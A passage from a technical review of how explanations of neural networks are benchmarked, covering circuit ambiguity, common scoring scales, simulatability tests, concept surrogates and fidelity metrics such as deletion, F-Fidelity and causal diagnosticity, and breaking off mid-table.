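Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm can ask more causal questions to tell the explanations apart, as in the two-pathway model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this when a behaviour has several sufficient causes. But the two-pathway example is easy because we already know which interventions to try. Suppose B copies X only in French prompts and stays at 0 in English ones. An interchange intervention between two English prompts then always sets B to 0, so {A} and {A, B} both pass. To tell them apart, a researcher has to think of testing French prompts. A perfect IIA score isn't enough to identify a single algorithm either, since Méloux and colleagues found many mappings with perfect scores. They suggest stricter criteria that account for all of a network's internal states and require a causal reason for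 leaving a component out.

A researcher can also accept the tie and report it. For the two-pathway model without interventions, reporting that either pathway suffices would be more accurate than naming one circuit, and would still exclude the empty circuit. A list of 45,543 interpretations would be useless to a reader, but a description of what they have in common might be useful.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for testing whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying what that interpretation is. The method makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compares internal representations. The two models count as equivalent if the variants of one resemble the other model as closely as they resemble their own original.

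To check it, they wrote six programs that determine whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting the numbers and two by counting them. They built 100 networks for each program, using a technique from Gupta and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between networks based on different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the IOI task, the average similarity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, making the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so if several circuits pass the causal test, the researcher has to choose one before making the comparison.

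Another response is to judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also cite a dispute about DAS, in which critics argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the model.

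This is a reasonable standard for an engineer, but the choice between explanations still matters. If someone accepts {A} and deletes A to stop the behaviour, the output won't change, because B still carries the signal. An explanation can therefore predict ordinary behaviour perfectly without showing how to control it.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring simpler or more general ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing the same for neural networks. They mention two research groups that studied the same model and produced explanations that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Their criteria include simplicity, success on new data, and the ability to connect separate observations. An explanation should also be "hard to vary", meaning that no small edit improves

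log(accuracy) − complexity

For the two-pathway model without interventions, {A} and {B} both meet this condition. Removing the node from either circuit ruins its accuracy, and adding the other node makes it more complex but no more accurate. {A, B} fails because either node can be dropped without losing accuracy. Once the data include interventions on single nodes, {A, B} is the only circuit that fits. So these criteria can exclude needlessly complicated explanations, but with too few interventions they favour an incomplete one. Simplicity also has several definitions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that these can rank explanations differently.

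### What a known mechanism repairs

If a designer built the two-pathway model, the designer already knows that it has two pathways. The benchmark can therefore penalize a method that returns only {A} for missing B, even though {A} reproduces every output. Compiling a network with Tracr also fixes what each component computes, because Tracr reserves a separate place for every variable. This removes most of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in interpreting neurons.

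InterpBench trains its networks with a strictness loss that penalises spare pathways outside the intended circuit. This makes the intended circuit a more trustworthy ground truth, but the benchmark then gives little information about how well discovery methods handle redundancy. A method that finds only one pathway could do well on these networks and still give incomplete explanations of ordinary ones.

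Even complete knowledge of a program doesn't determine which edges belong to its circuit, because the answer also depends on how the edges are tested. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with the Tracr model that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One edge, from the input to the second attention layer, supplies only the position of each letter. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only if it is tested by setting the activation to zero, which removes the position information.

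An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit as its reference, but tested three discovery methods that replace activations with ones from other prompts or approximate doing so. None fully recovered the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and changed the reference circuit to match the type of ablation the methods use. All three then recovered the new reference circuit perfectly.

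## Comparing different kinds of explanation on one scale

Most benchmarks so far compare explanations of the same kind, such as one heat map with another or one circuit with another. Someone choosing a tool may have to compare a heat map with a list of concept effects, a circuit or a sentence. These explanations describe different things, so a benchmark has to translate them into a common form before scoring them. Any error that the translation adds or removes changes the score.

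### What a translation adds and removes

Many heat maps show only how strongly a feature mattered, while a concept effect also has a direction. If a benchmark discards all signs so it can compare the two, an explanation that gets every direction backwards can still receive a perfect score. Setting negative values to zero instead removes real effects from an accurate explanation. In BackX, the handling of signs affected scores even within a single kind of explanation.

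Units cause a similar problem. Suppose a bank's model raises an applicant's score by 0.002 for every pound of income and by 0.5 for every year of age. Age ranks first by gradient. If the bank records income in thousands of pounds instead, the gradient for income becomes 2 and income ranks first, although every applicant's score stays the same.

Scaling each list to sum to 1 removes the units, but it can spread an error in one value to the others. If the true effects are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and an explanation gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), only the last value is wrong. After scaling, the explanation becomes (0.33, 0.27, 0.40), and all three values are wrong. The sum of the absolute errors rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

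A heat map scores pixels, so comparing it with a list of parts requires combining the pixel scores within each part, and the method used can change the ranking. Suppose a bird's wings cover 100 pixels with an importance of 0.01 each, and its beak covers 10 pixels with an importance of 0.05 each. Adding up the scores ranks the wings first, at 1.0 to 0.5, while averaging them ranks the beak first, at 0.05 to 0.01.

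Some ways of converting explanations to a common form drop part of their content. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, a preliminary doctoral project by Moustafa, compares LIME, which gives weights, with Anchor, which gives rules. The benchmark reduces both to lists of features and checks them against the features that generated the label. A rule such as "income above 50 and debt below 10" becomes "income, debt", so a rule with the right features but the wrong thresholds scores as well as the correct rule.

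Wording alone can have a large effect. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied three small language models that answer questions about a passage. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. These are the average gains in exactly correct predictions.

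| What the predictor received | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| The same sentence and its most influential words | 8.6 |
| The most influential words | −0.3 |
| A language model's rewrite of the selected evidence | 2.1 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | 3.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 21.5 |

The first two rows contain the same sentence, but adding more of the attribution's output lowered the gain. Whether attributions or rationales score higher on this scale could therefore depend on which version of each a benchmark uses.

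Methods also differ in the information they need. LIME needs only a model's outputs, circuit discovery needs its internals, and the fine-tuned matcher that did best on LIBERTy needed labelled training texts. Benchmarks can even out some of these differences. For example, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) ensures that each type of explanation reveals the same number of distinct words or word pieces. But circuit discovery can't work without access to the network's internals. In such cases, a benchmark can only report the access next to the score, so that readers don't credit the method for an advantage that came from better information.

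### One case under several scoring rules

After the translation, the benchmark still needs a comparison function. Suppose three changes would raise a loan applicant's score by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Explanation A gives 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, and explanation B gives 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. A's estimates are all close, but it ranks the second change above the first. B ranks all three changes correctly, but its first two estimates are far off.

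| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | B |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 0.993 | 0.826 | A |
| Summed absolute error | 0.12 | 0.80 | A |
| L2 distance | 0.08 | 0.52 | A |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.007 | 0.511 | A |

An applicant who can make only one change and wants the largest gain should follow B, because they would gain 0.1 points less by following A. But if the applicant needs 0.3 points and can make only the second change, A correctly predicts that this is enough, while B would lead them to give up.

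Top-k overlap suits a reader who will see only a few features, such as a loan applicant who receives the two main reasons for a refusal. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of the explanation's k most important features that are also among the true top k. The value of k should match the number of features the reader will see, because it can change the result. A scores 0 with k = 1 and 1 with k = 2.

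Rank agreement is useful for deciding which features to investigate first, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as order-faithfulness. Cosine similarity suits heat maps with arbitrary scales because it does not depend on their overall magnitude. It also penalizes errors lightly. B scores 0.826 even though it gives the second change a fifth of its true effect.

The summed absolute error is useful for dividing up credit or blame because, when both lists sum to 1, half of it is the share that went to the wrong feature, which is 6% for A and 40% for B. L2 distance is better for people who use the numbers as forecasts and for whom one large mistake is worse than several small ones. The divergence suits an audit in which overlooking a cause is the most serious error, since it would be infinite if B had given the third change exactly zero. It also needs non-negative shares, so it can't be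 used on signed effects without another translation.

### How scattered current practice is

The VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues shows how little agreement there is on these choices. It sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The median group draws on five publications, and eight groups draw on only one. The largest group, which draws on 119, compares explanations with annotated or synthetic answers. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly.

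Dembinsky and colleagues classify metrics by the property they measure, the type of explanation they accept, and how far they intervene in the data or the model. The types are feature attributions, concept explanations, examples, simple stand-in models and explanations in words, with no separate type for circuits. Twenty-five groups of metrics apply to attributions, but the literature directly supports only six for concept explanations and two for explanations in words. Dembinsky and colleagues think adaptation could raise the last two numbers to 22 and 17, though they found no published use of the adapted versions.

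Nineteen groups of metrics accept only one type of explanation, and 15 could in principle accept all five. But those 15 include the size of an explanation and the time it takes to compute, which are easy to compare because neither depends on whether the explanation is true. The classification also records only which types of explanation a metric can take as input, not whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing for a heat map as for a sentence. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

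The review treats a sentence that only restates an attribution in words as an attribution, and recommends evaluating the original numbers. This is sensible for testing whether the method is faithful, but it would miss the differences that Hong and Roth measured, which matter if people will read only the sentence.

### Scoring the interventions that an explanation predicts

The main proposal for a common scale is to turn every explanation into predictions of what interventions will do and score those predictions. The error formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has this form. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to attributions, defining them as faithful if they predict the effects of a declared family of interventions within a stated tolerance. The interventions must also be valid. For example, masking words is valid only if the model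 saw masked text during training.

Comparing predictions removes the need to compare a subgraph with a sentence. Running a circuit on the changed input gives its prediction. Concept effects are already predictions. For an attribution, a common rule is to add up the values assigned to the features that change. In the loan example, A predicts that the second and third changes together will raise the score by 0.55 and B predicts 0.10, while the true gain is 0.5.

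The adding rule is itself a translation, however. For the applicant with a guarantor, a steady income and a clean record, the exact Shapley values were (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Under the adding rule, removing the guarantor should lower the output by 2/3, but the bank would still approve the loan. The Shapley values are correct, and the error comes from reading them as effects of single removals. Responsibilities of 1/2 support better predictions if the reader knows the definition. They imply that no single removal will change the decision but some pair of removals will. They don't identify the pair, so the fair prediction for removing the income and the record together is "unknown".

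A scoring system therefore needs a rule for questions that an explanation doesn't address. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets the observer decline to predict an output when the explanation doesn't bear on it, and gives separate scores for how widely an explanation applies and how precise its predictions are. Without this separation, an explanation like "mostly the first input" would either lose points for every question it doesn't address or get a perfect score for answering only one.

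Comparing explanations also requires choosing which interventions to test them on. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that no explanation fitted to one neighbourhood of inputs can be good in all neighbourhoods. For example, the line 2x − 1 is an excellent explanation of f = x² near x = 1. At x = 1.1 it predicts 1.20, and the true value is 1.21, but at x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9. The paper concludes that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

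I think intervention prediction is still the best common scale available, because causal explanations are meant to describe the effects of interventions. But it doesn't measure whether people can use the explanation. A table listing the result of every possible intervention would score perfectly but be too long to read, so comparisons should be between explanations of similar length.

### When the predictor does the work

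Numerical explanations can be converted into predictions by arithmetic, but a reader has to interpret a written explanation to make predictions from it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which predates the current benchmarks, tested readers this way. It asked people to predict a model's output on new inputs, or on altered versions of an input whose explanation they had seen, and compared their accuracy before and after they saw explanations. LIME improved both kinds of prediction on tabular data, but no method clearly improved both on text. Researchers now often use language models instead of people as the readers.

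A good reader might have predicted correctly without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with the *normalised simulatability gain*,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an increase from 80% to 85% gives 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. They tested the written explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients whose records differed in at most two features. The pairs came from real datasets, which avoids medically impossible patients. The gain was between 11% and 37%, averaged over five predictor models. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

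Subtracting the baseline doesn't reveal what the predictor learned. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points in predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that also applies to other models, such as what the passage contains. Mayne and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanations helped more.

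*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compares concepts, attributions and written rationales on one scale by having language models use them to predict the outputs of text classifiers. It balances the test cases so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, predictors still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the "dentist" concept with words about teeth and another with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both had an average score of 0.712.

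Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" doesn't solve the problem. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that reveals only which label means "surgeon", and it beat every real concept method. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023) takes a more promising approach. It uses questions without objectively correct answers, so an explanation can't help simply by teaching the predictor the right answer.

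### Surrogates for concept explanations

The same problem can arise without a language model. Many concept methods for images describe a network's last internal layer using a few directions, each meant to represent a concept such as a wheel, and give each concept an importance for each class. To check whether these explanations reproduce the network's output, a benchmark needs a *surrogate*, a function that calculates an output from the explanation. A trained surrogate may learn what the explanation left out.

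Suppose the layer contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is h₁. An explanation claims that the concepts are

p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂

with importances of 1 and 0. Taken at its word, it predicts an output of h₁ + h₂, which is wrong whenever h₂ isn't zero. But a trained surrogate can discover that ½p + ½q = h₁ and match the network perfectly. The two halves came from training the surrogate, and the explanation gets the credit for them.

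In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested surrogates with explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The network was a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs by object. Its last layer is linear, so its weights provide an exact explanation. They started with this explanation, then randomised the concepts' importances, and finally randomised the concept directions as well. Their own surrogate, SURF, requires no training. It multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance and adds up the results. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network chose the same class.

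| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's (trained, about 1 million parameters) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's (reconstructs the layer) | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate scored a random explanation at 97.6% and the exact one at 9.0%. The surrogate's spare capacity could explain the high score for the random explanation, but not the low score for the exact one. The scores also depend on the training objective, since both explanations scored about 6% under a different one. Under either objective, the score is a poor measure of the explanation. ICE's surrogate ignores the importances, so it can't detect that they are random.

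Random importances hardly affect even SURF when it is based only on which class is most probable. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also measure how much probability falls on the wrong classes. On this measure, the exact explanation has an error of 0 and the one with random importances has an error of 0.86.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept methods with five concepts per output. On the object photographs, a sparse autoencoder did best, misplacing 19.5% of the probability. ICE chose the same class as the network on 98.9% of images but misplaced 62.8% of the probability. They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

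That conclusion depends partly on SURF's translation. SURF has the same form as the layer it checks, and it treats every importance as a multiplier. ConceptSHAP's importances are Shapley values, and CRAFT's come from a sensitivity analysis, so neither set was necessarily meant to be used as multipliers. SURF is also limited to the last layer. It uses ordinary test images instead of interventions, so a surrogate could match the network on every image and still wrongly predict the effect of removing a concept.

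### One ranking or a score for each question

A single ranking helps a company choose one explanation tool. If a table reports twenty separate scores, each developer can advertise the one on which their own method does best. Dembinsky and colleagues describe several proposals for merging scores, including weighted sums and harmonic means, but found no consensus on how to do it.

Merging can hide what the score measures. Moustafa's overall score is

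½ (W₁ × fidelity + W₂ × presentation)

where both parts run up to 100, the presentation part rewards short explanations and wide coverage, and the user sets the weights. Suppose one method scores 80 for fidelity and 40 for presentation, and another scores 60 and 70. With both weights at 1, the less faithful method wins by 65 to 60. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it loses by 62.5 to 70. Adjustable weights are better than hidden ones, but fidelity should have its own column, because brevity can't compensate for an explanation that is false.

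It is harder to judge whether to merge different measures of fidelity. The order of methods can depend on the question asked, as shown by the reversal between Saliency and B-ReX on Boolean formulae and by the three-number example of A and B. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a large class of fidelity measures into the comparisons they make, the quantity they compute for each comparison, and the rule that combines the results. Readers can then see which of these choices differ between two measures and ask what would justify them for a particular use.

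I would report a score for each question and combine the scores only for a stated use. If a bank knows that 70% of its customers want to know which change would help most and 30% want to know by how much, it can reasonably use those shares as weights. The resulting ranking is meaningful for that bank, but another bank may need a different one.

In the benchmark by Kumar and Ahuja, the sparse autoencoder beats CDISCO, another concept method, on every reported measure in all three tasks, so it ranks higher whatever positive weights the measures are given. Its comparison with MCD, which represents each concept by several directions, is less clear. The sparse autoencoder misplaces less than half as much probability as MCD on the object photographs. But in the face attribute task, MCD's explanations reproduce the correct attributes 96.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder.

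## Checking fidelity scores and using them where no mechanism is known

Kumar and Ahuja could test their surrogate on a network for which they had an exact explanation. An ordinary fraud detector or language model has no known exact explanation, so people usually test an explanation by removing the features it names and seeing whether the output changes. Such tests assume that erasing relevant parts of an input should change the decision and erasing irrelevant parts shouldn't. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. It fails for the loan applicant who had more than the bank required, because removing the guarantor, a relevant feature, wouldn't have changed the decision.

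### Four scores based on removing features

Two common scores for heat maps are *deletion* and *insertion*. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the probability of the predicted class as they are removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area is about 0.24. A slower decline of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0 gives about 0.54. Insertion starts with the pixels removed and adds them back in the same order, so a larger area is better. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, relate deletion to necessity and insertion to sufficiency.

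The other two are for text, where an explanation often consists of a few selected words, called a rationale. If s is the probability of the predicted class, x the text and R the rationale, then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the selected words support the prediction by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without them.

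These two can disagree about the same pair of explanations. Suppose a model gives the review "superb, not bad" these probabilities of being positive, depending on which words remain:

| Words left in the review | Probability |
|---|---|
| superb, not bad | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| not bad | 0.7 |
| not | 0.5 |
| superb, bad | 0.4 |

The rationale "superb" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2, while "not" has 0.4 and 0.5. "Superb" is therefore better on sufficiency, and "not" is better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, *infidelity*. Infidelity is the average squared error when an attribution's numbers are used to predict how much a change to the input will move the output.

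### Inputs unlike the training data

All these scores are computed by running the model on an altered input. A network trained on whole photographs has had little or no training on ones with parts blacked out, so its response to them may have little to do with the missing pixels. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. For example, if a network classifies a photograph of a husky as "crossword puzzle" once black squares cover parts of the dog, the probability of "husky" has dropped partly because of what the squares look like. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that plain removal sometimes leads to higher scores for completely random explanations than for ones that match the ground truth.

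*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same objection to perturbation methods in general, so the problem affects the methods as well as the scores. ROAR's remedy is to retrain on images with the highlighted pixels removed, but this changes the model, and the pattern of holes can reveal the image's class. If an explanation method always highlights the left side of cats and the right side of dogs, the retrained model can tell them apart by where the hole is, and its accuracy stays high even if the method found the right pixels.

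### A decision tree as the known answer

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four such scores on decision trees. A decision tree predicts by checking one pixel at a time and following a path of yes-or-no answers. The researchers took the pixels on that path as the explanation and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how well each check had sorted the training images. Because the tree had followed exactly that path, they regarded this explanation as perfect and expected perfect scores.

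The researchers used two datasets, each with 52,000 synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels. The images show circles, squares and crosses, and the number of each determines the label. The backgrounds are plain black in the first dataset and textured in the second. The scores below are averages over the 2,000 images in each dataset that they kept out of training.

| Score | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
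|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The first two scores measure the correlation between the importance of the perturbed pixels and the resulting change in output. Region Perturbation removes regions in order of importance and averages the drop in output.

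The abstract says the best score is 30% away from its expected value, but the best average in the results is 0.787, which is 21% below the expected value of 1. The 30% may come from the standard deviation of that average, 0.296. The paper also says all four scores were worse on the textured images, but Region Perturbation was slightly better on them.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't reliable enough for real use. They attribute the problem to unfamiliar inputs, which blackening pixels creates more easily on a textured background than on a black one. But part of the gap probably comes from the explanation they treated as perfect. Suppose a tree checks pixel A first and predicts 1 if it is bright. If A is dark, the tree checks pixel B and predicts 0.6 if B is bright and 0 if it is dark. For an image where A is black and B is bright, the path includes both pixels.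 Blackening B lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, but blackening A does nothing because A is already black. A score based on blackening pixels will count the weight on A as an error, even though the tree checked A and brightening it would change the prediction.

Impurity weights also don't predict how far the output will move. The label formula only produces values between −0.92 and 0.92, so no perturbation can change a tree's output by more than about 1.83, or 3.4 when squared. An average infidelity of 86 million must therefore come almost entirely from the size of the explanation's values. Region Perturbation has a different problem. If a tree predicts 0.5 for an image and never goes below 0 as regions are removed, the average drop can't exceed 0.5, however good the explanation is.

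A user can't treat a score of 0.3 as evidence of a bad explanation, because in the trees even an exact account of the path can get 0.3. The tree results don't show, however, that the scores are wrong by 21% or 30%.

### F-Fidelity's correction

Zheng and colleagues try to make altered inputs familiar to the model before they test anything. F-Fidelity works in three steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share β of the whole input.
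2. Take the s features that the explanation ranks highest and remove a random sample of them, never more than the limit from step 1. Measure how much accuracy falls.
3. Do the same with the features that the explanation ranks lowest.

For an image of 1,000 pixels and β = 0.1, the limit is 100 pixels. If an explanation names 400 pixels and the tester wants to remove half of them, the tester can remove only 100 instead of 200. The parts removed at random in step 1 don't depend on any explanation, so the copy can't learn the answer from which pixels are missing, and one round of fine-tuning is enough to test every method.

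To check the score, Zheng and colleagues took a heat map and replaced increasing proportions of it with noise, from 0% to 100% in six steps. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse, so the correct order of the heat maps is known. The table shows the rank correlation between this order and each score when the most important pixels are removed first. A correlation of −1 means perfect agreement, and 1 means the order is exactly reversed.

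| Images and heat map | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

R-Fidelity, an earlier score, also removes random samples but doesn't fine-tune the model. It does as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so the random sampling seems to account for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning helps on CIFAR-100 with GradCAM and on a dataset of mechanical faults. On the faults dataset, it raises the correlation for removing the least important features first from 0.53 to 0.86, where 1 is best. With one type of text classifier on movie reviews, even plain removal recovered the order perfectly.

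Gradually replacing an explanation with noise produces versions whose order is known, but the model's mechanism remains unknown. An edge detector's outline would also get worse as noise replaced it, so a score could rank all six versions correctly even though none of them describes the model. F-Fidelity also measures the fine-tuned copy, which may use different features from the original, so it doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' requirement that testing leave the model unchanged.

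Zheng and colleagues also prove that their score can estimate how many features matter. Suppose 40 pixels matter and the limit is 20 removals. If the explanation names exactly those 40, all 20 removed pixels are important. If it names 80, only about 10 of the 20 are, so accuracy falls less. The score therefore peaks when the explanation names the right number of pixels. The proof assumes that the explanation already ranks the pixels correctly, but people usually use a fidelity score to find out whether it does.

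### Editing a model to create true and false explanations

Adding noise to a verbal explanation produces nonsense, so researchers need another way to create bad examples. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined the *diagnosticity* of a score as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend this measure to language models by editing the facts that a model uses.

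For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one version of the model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first model's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's. Their measure, Causal Diagnosticity, is

D(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(eᵢ) > F(e′ᵢ)]

where F is the score under test, n is the number of pairs, and eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same edited model's answer. The bracket counts 1 if the faithful explanation gets the higher score and 0 otherwise.

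They built four tasks in which the edits change the reason but not the answer.

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete pairs such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One version can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other, an edit has moved a capital elsewhere, so the model can use only the fact that each city is in its country.
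- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still 2 if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that require several facts, one of which differs between the versions.

The main experiments edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. The explanations were synthetic, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited facts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second.

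| Score and what it checks | Facts | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation after the answer** | | | | |
| CC-SHAP: do the same input words drive the answer and the explanation? | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| Simulatability: does the explanation help predict the answer? | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits: does it mention an added word that changed the answer? | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
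| **Reasoning before the answer** | | | | |
| Early Answering: does cutting the reasoning short matter? | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens: does replacing it with dots matter? | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes: do errors in it matter? | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing: does the answer survive rewording? | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
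| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these numbers with 0.5, the value for random guessing. No score is significantly above 0.5 in every case. Paraphrasing comes closest, with all eight values above 0.5 but only five significantly. On multi-hop reasoning, no score is significantly above 0.5, although 200 questions are too few to detect a small advantage reliably.

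The values near zero mostly reflect how the formula treats ties. Counterfactual Edits and Simulatability have only a few possible outputs, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A score that passed or failed each explanation with equal probability would rank the faithful one higher in only a quarter of pairs, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for it. A score that tied every pair would have a value of 0. Zaman and Srivastava report that continuous versions of the scores always do better than pass-or-fail versions, with Filler Tokens rising from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen on fact checking. Much of this rise could come from breaking ties, and counting each tie as half a success would show how much.

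The method also depends on whether the edits worked. One check was whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more probable under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but for analogies it was less than half the time, probably because the edits contradict well-known facts about capitals. Some of the analogy explanations labelled faithful may therefore not have been, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on Gemma's analogies hard to interpret.

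On fact checking, the cleanest of the four tasks, Filler Tokens scores 0.82 on Qwen but 0.28 on Gemma, where it usually ranks the wrong explanation higher. Anyone who had validated it only on Qwen would have wrongly trusted it on Gemma. Results showed no clear trend with model size across Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

### Raising a score without a better explanation

A developer can also raise these scores on purpose. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They exploited the difference between normal texts and the inputs used to compute the scores, which are either a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed.

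Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives a full review 0.9, its rationale alone 0.6 and the remaining words 0.7. Sufficiency is 0.3 and comprehensiveness is 0.2. The developer then trains the classifier to return 0.9 for isolated rationales and 0 for texts with the rationale missing. Sufficiency becomes a perfect 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.9, while customers who submit complete reviews see no difference. A company that builds both the model and its explanations could improve its published scores this way. Hsia and colleagues also inflated EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to resist explanations that merely encode the predicted label, using a simple method that produces such explanations.

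Chowdhury and colleagues kept the model unchanged and designed an explanation method, SHAPE, to do well on the deletion and insertion metrics. SHAPE applies thousands of random masks to an image and scores each pixel by how much the prediction changes when that pixel is hidden. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, it beat three established methods on both metrics.

| Method, ResNet-101 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
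|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 0.844 | 0.088 |
| RISE | 0.788 | 0.150 |
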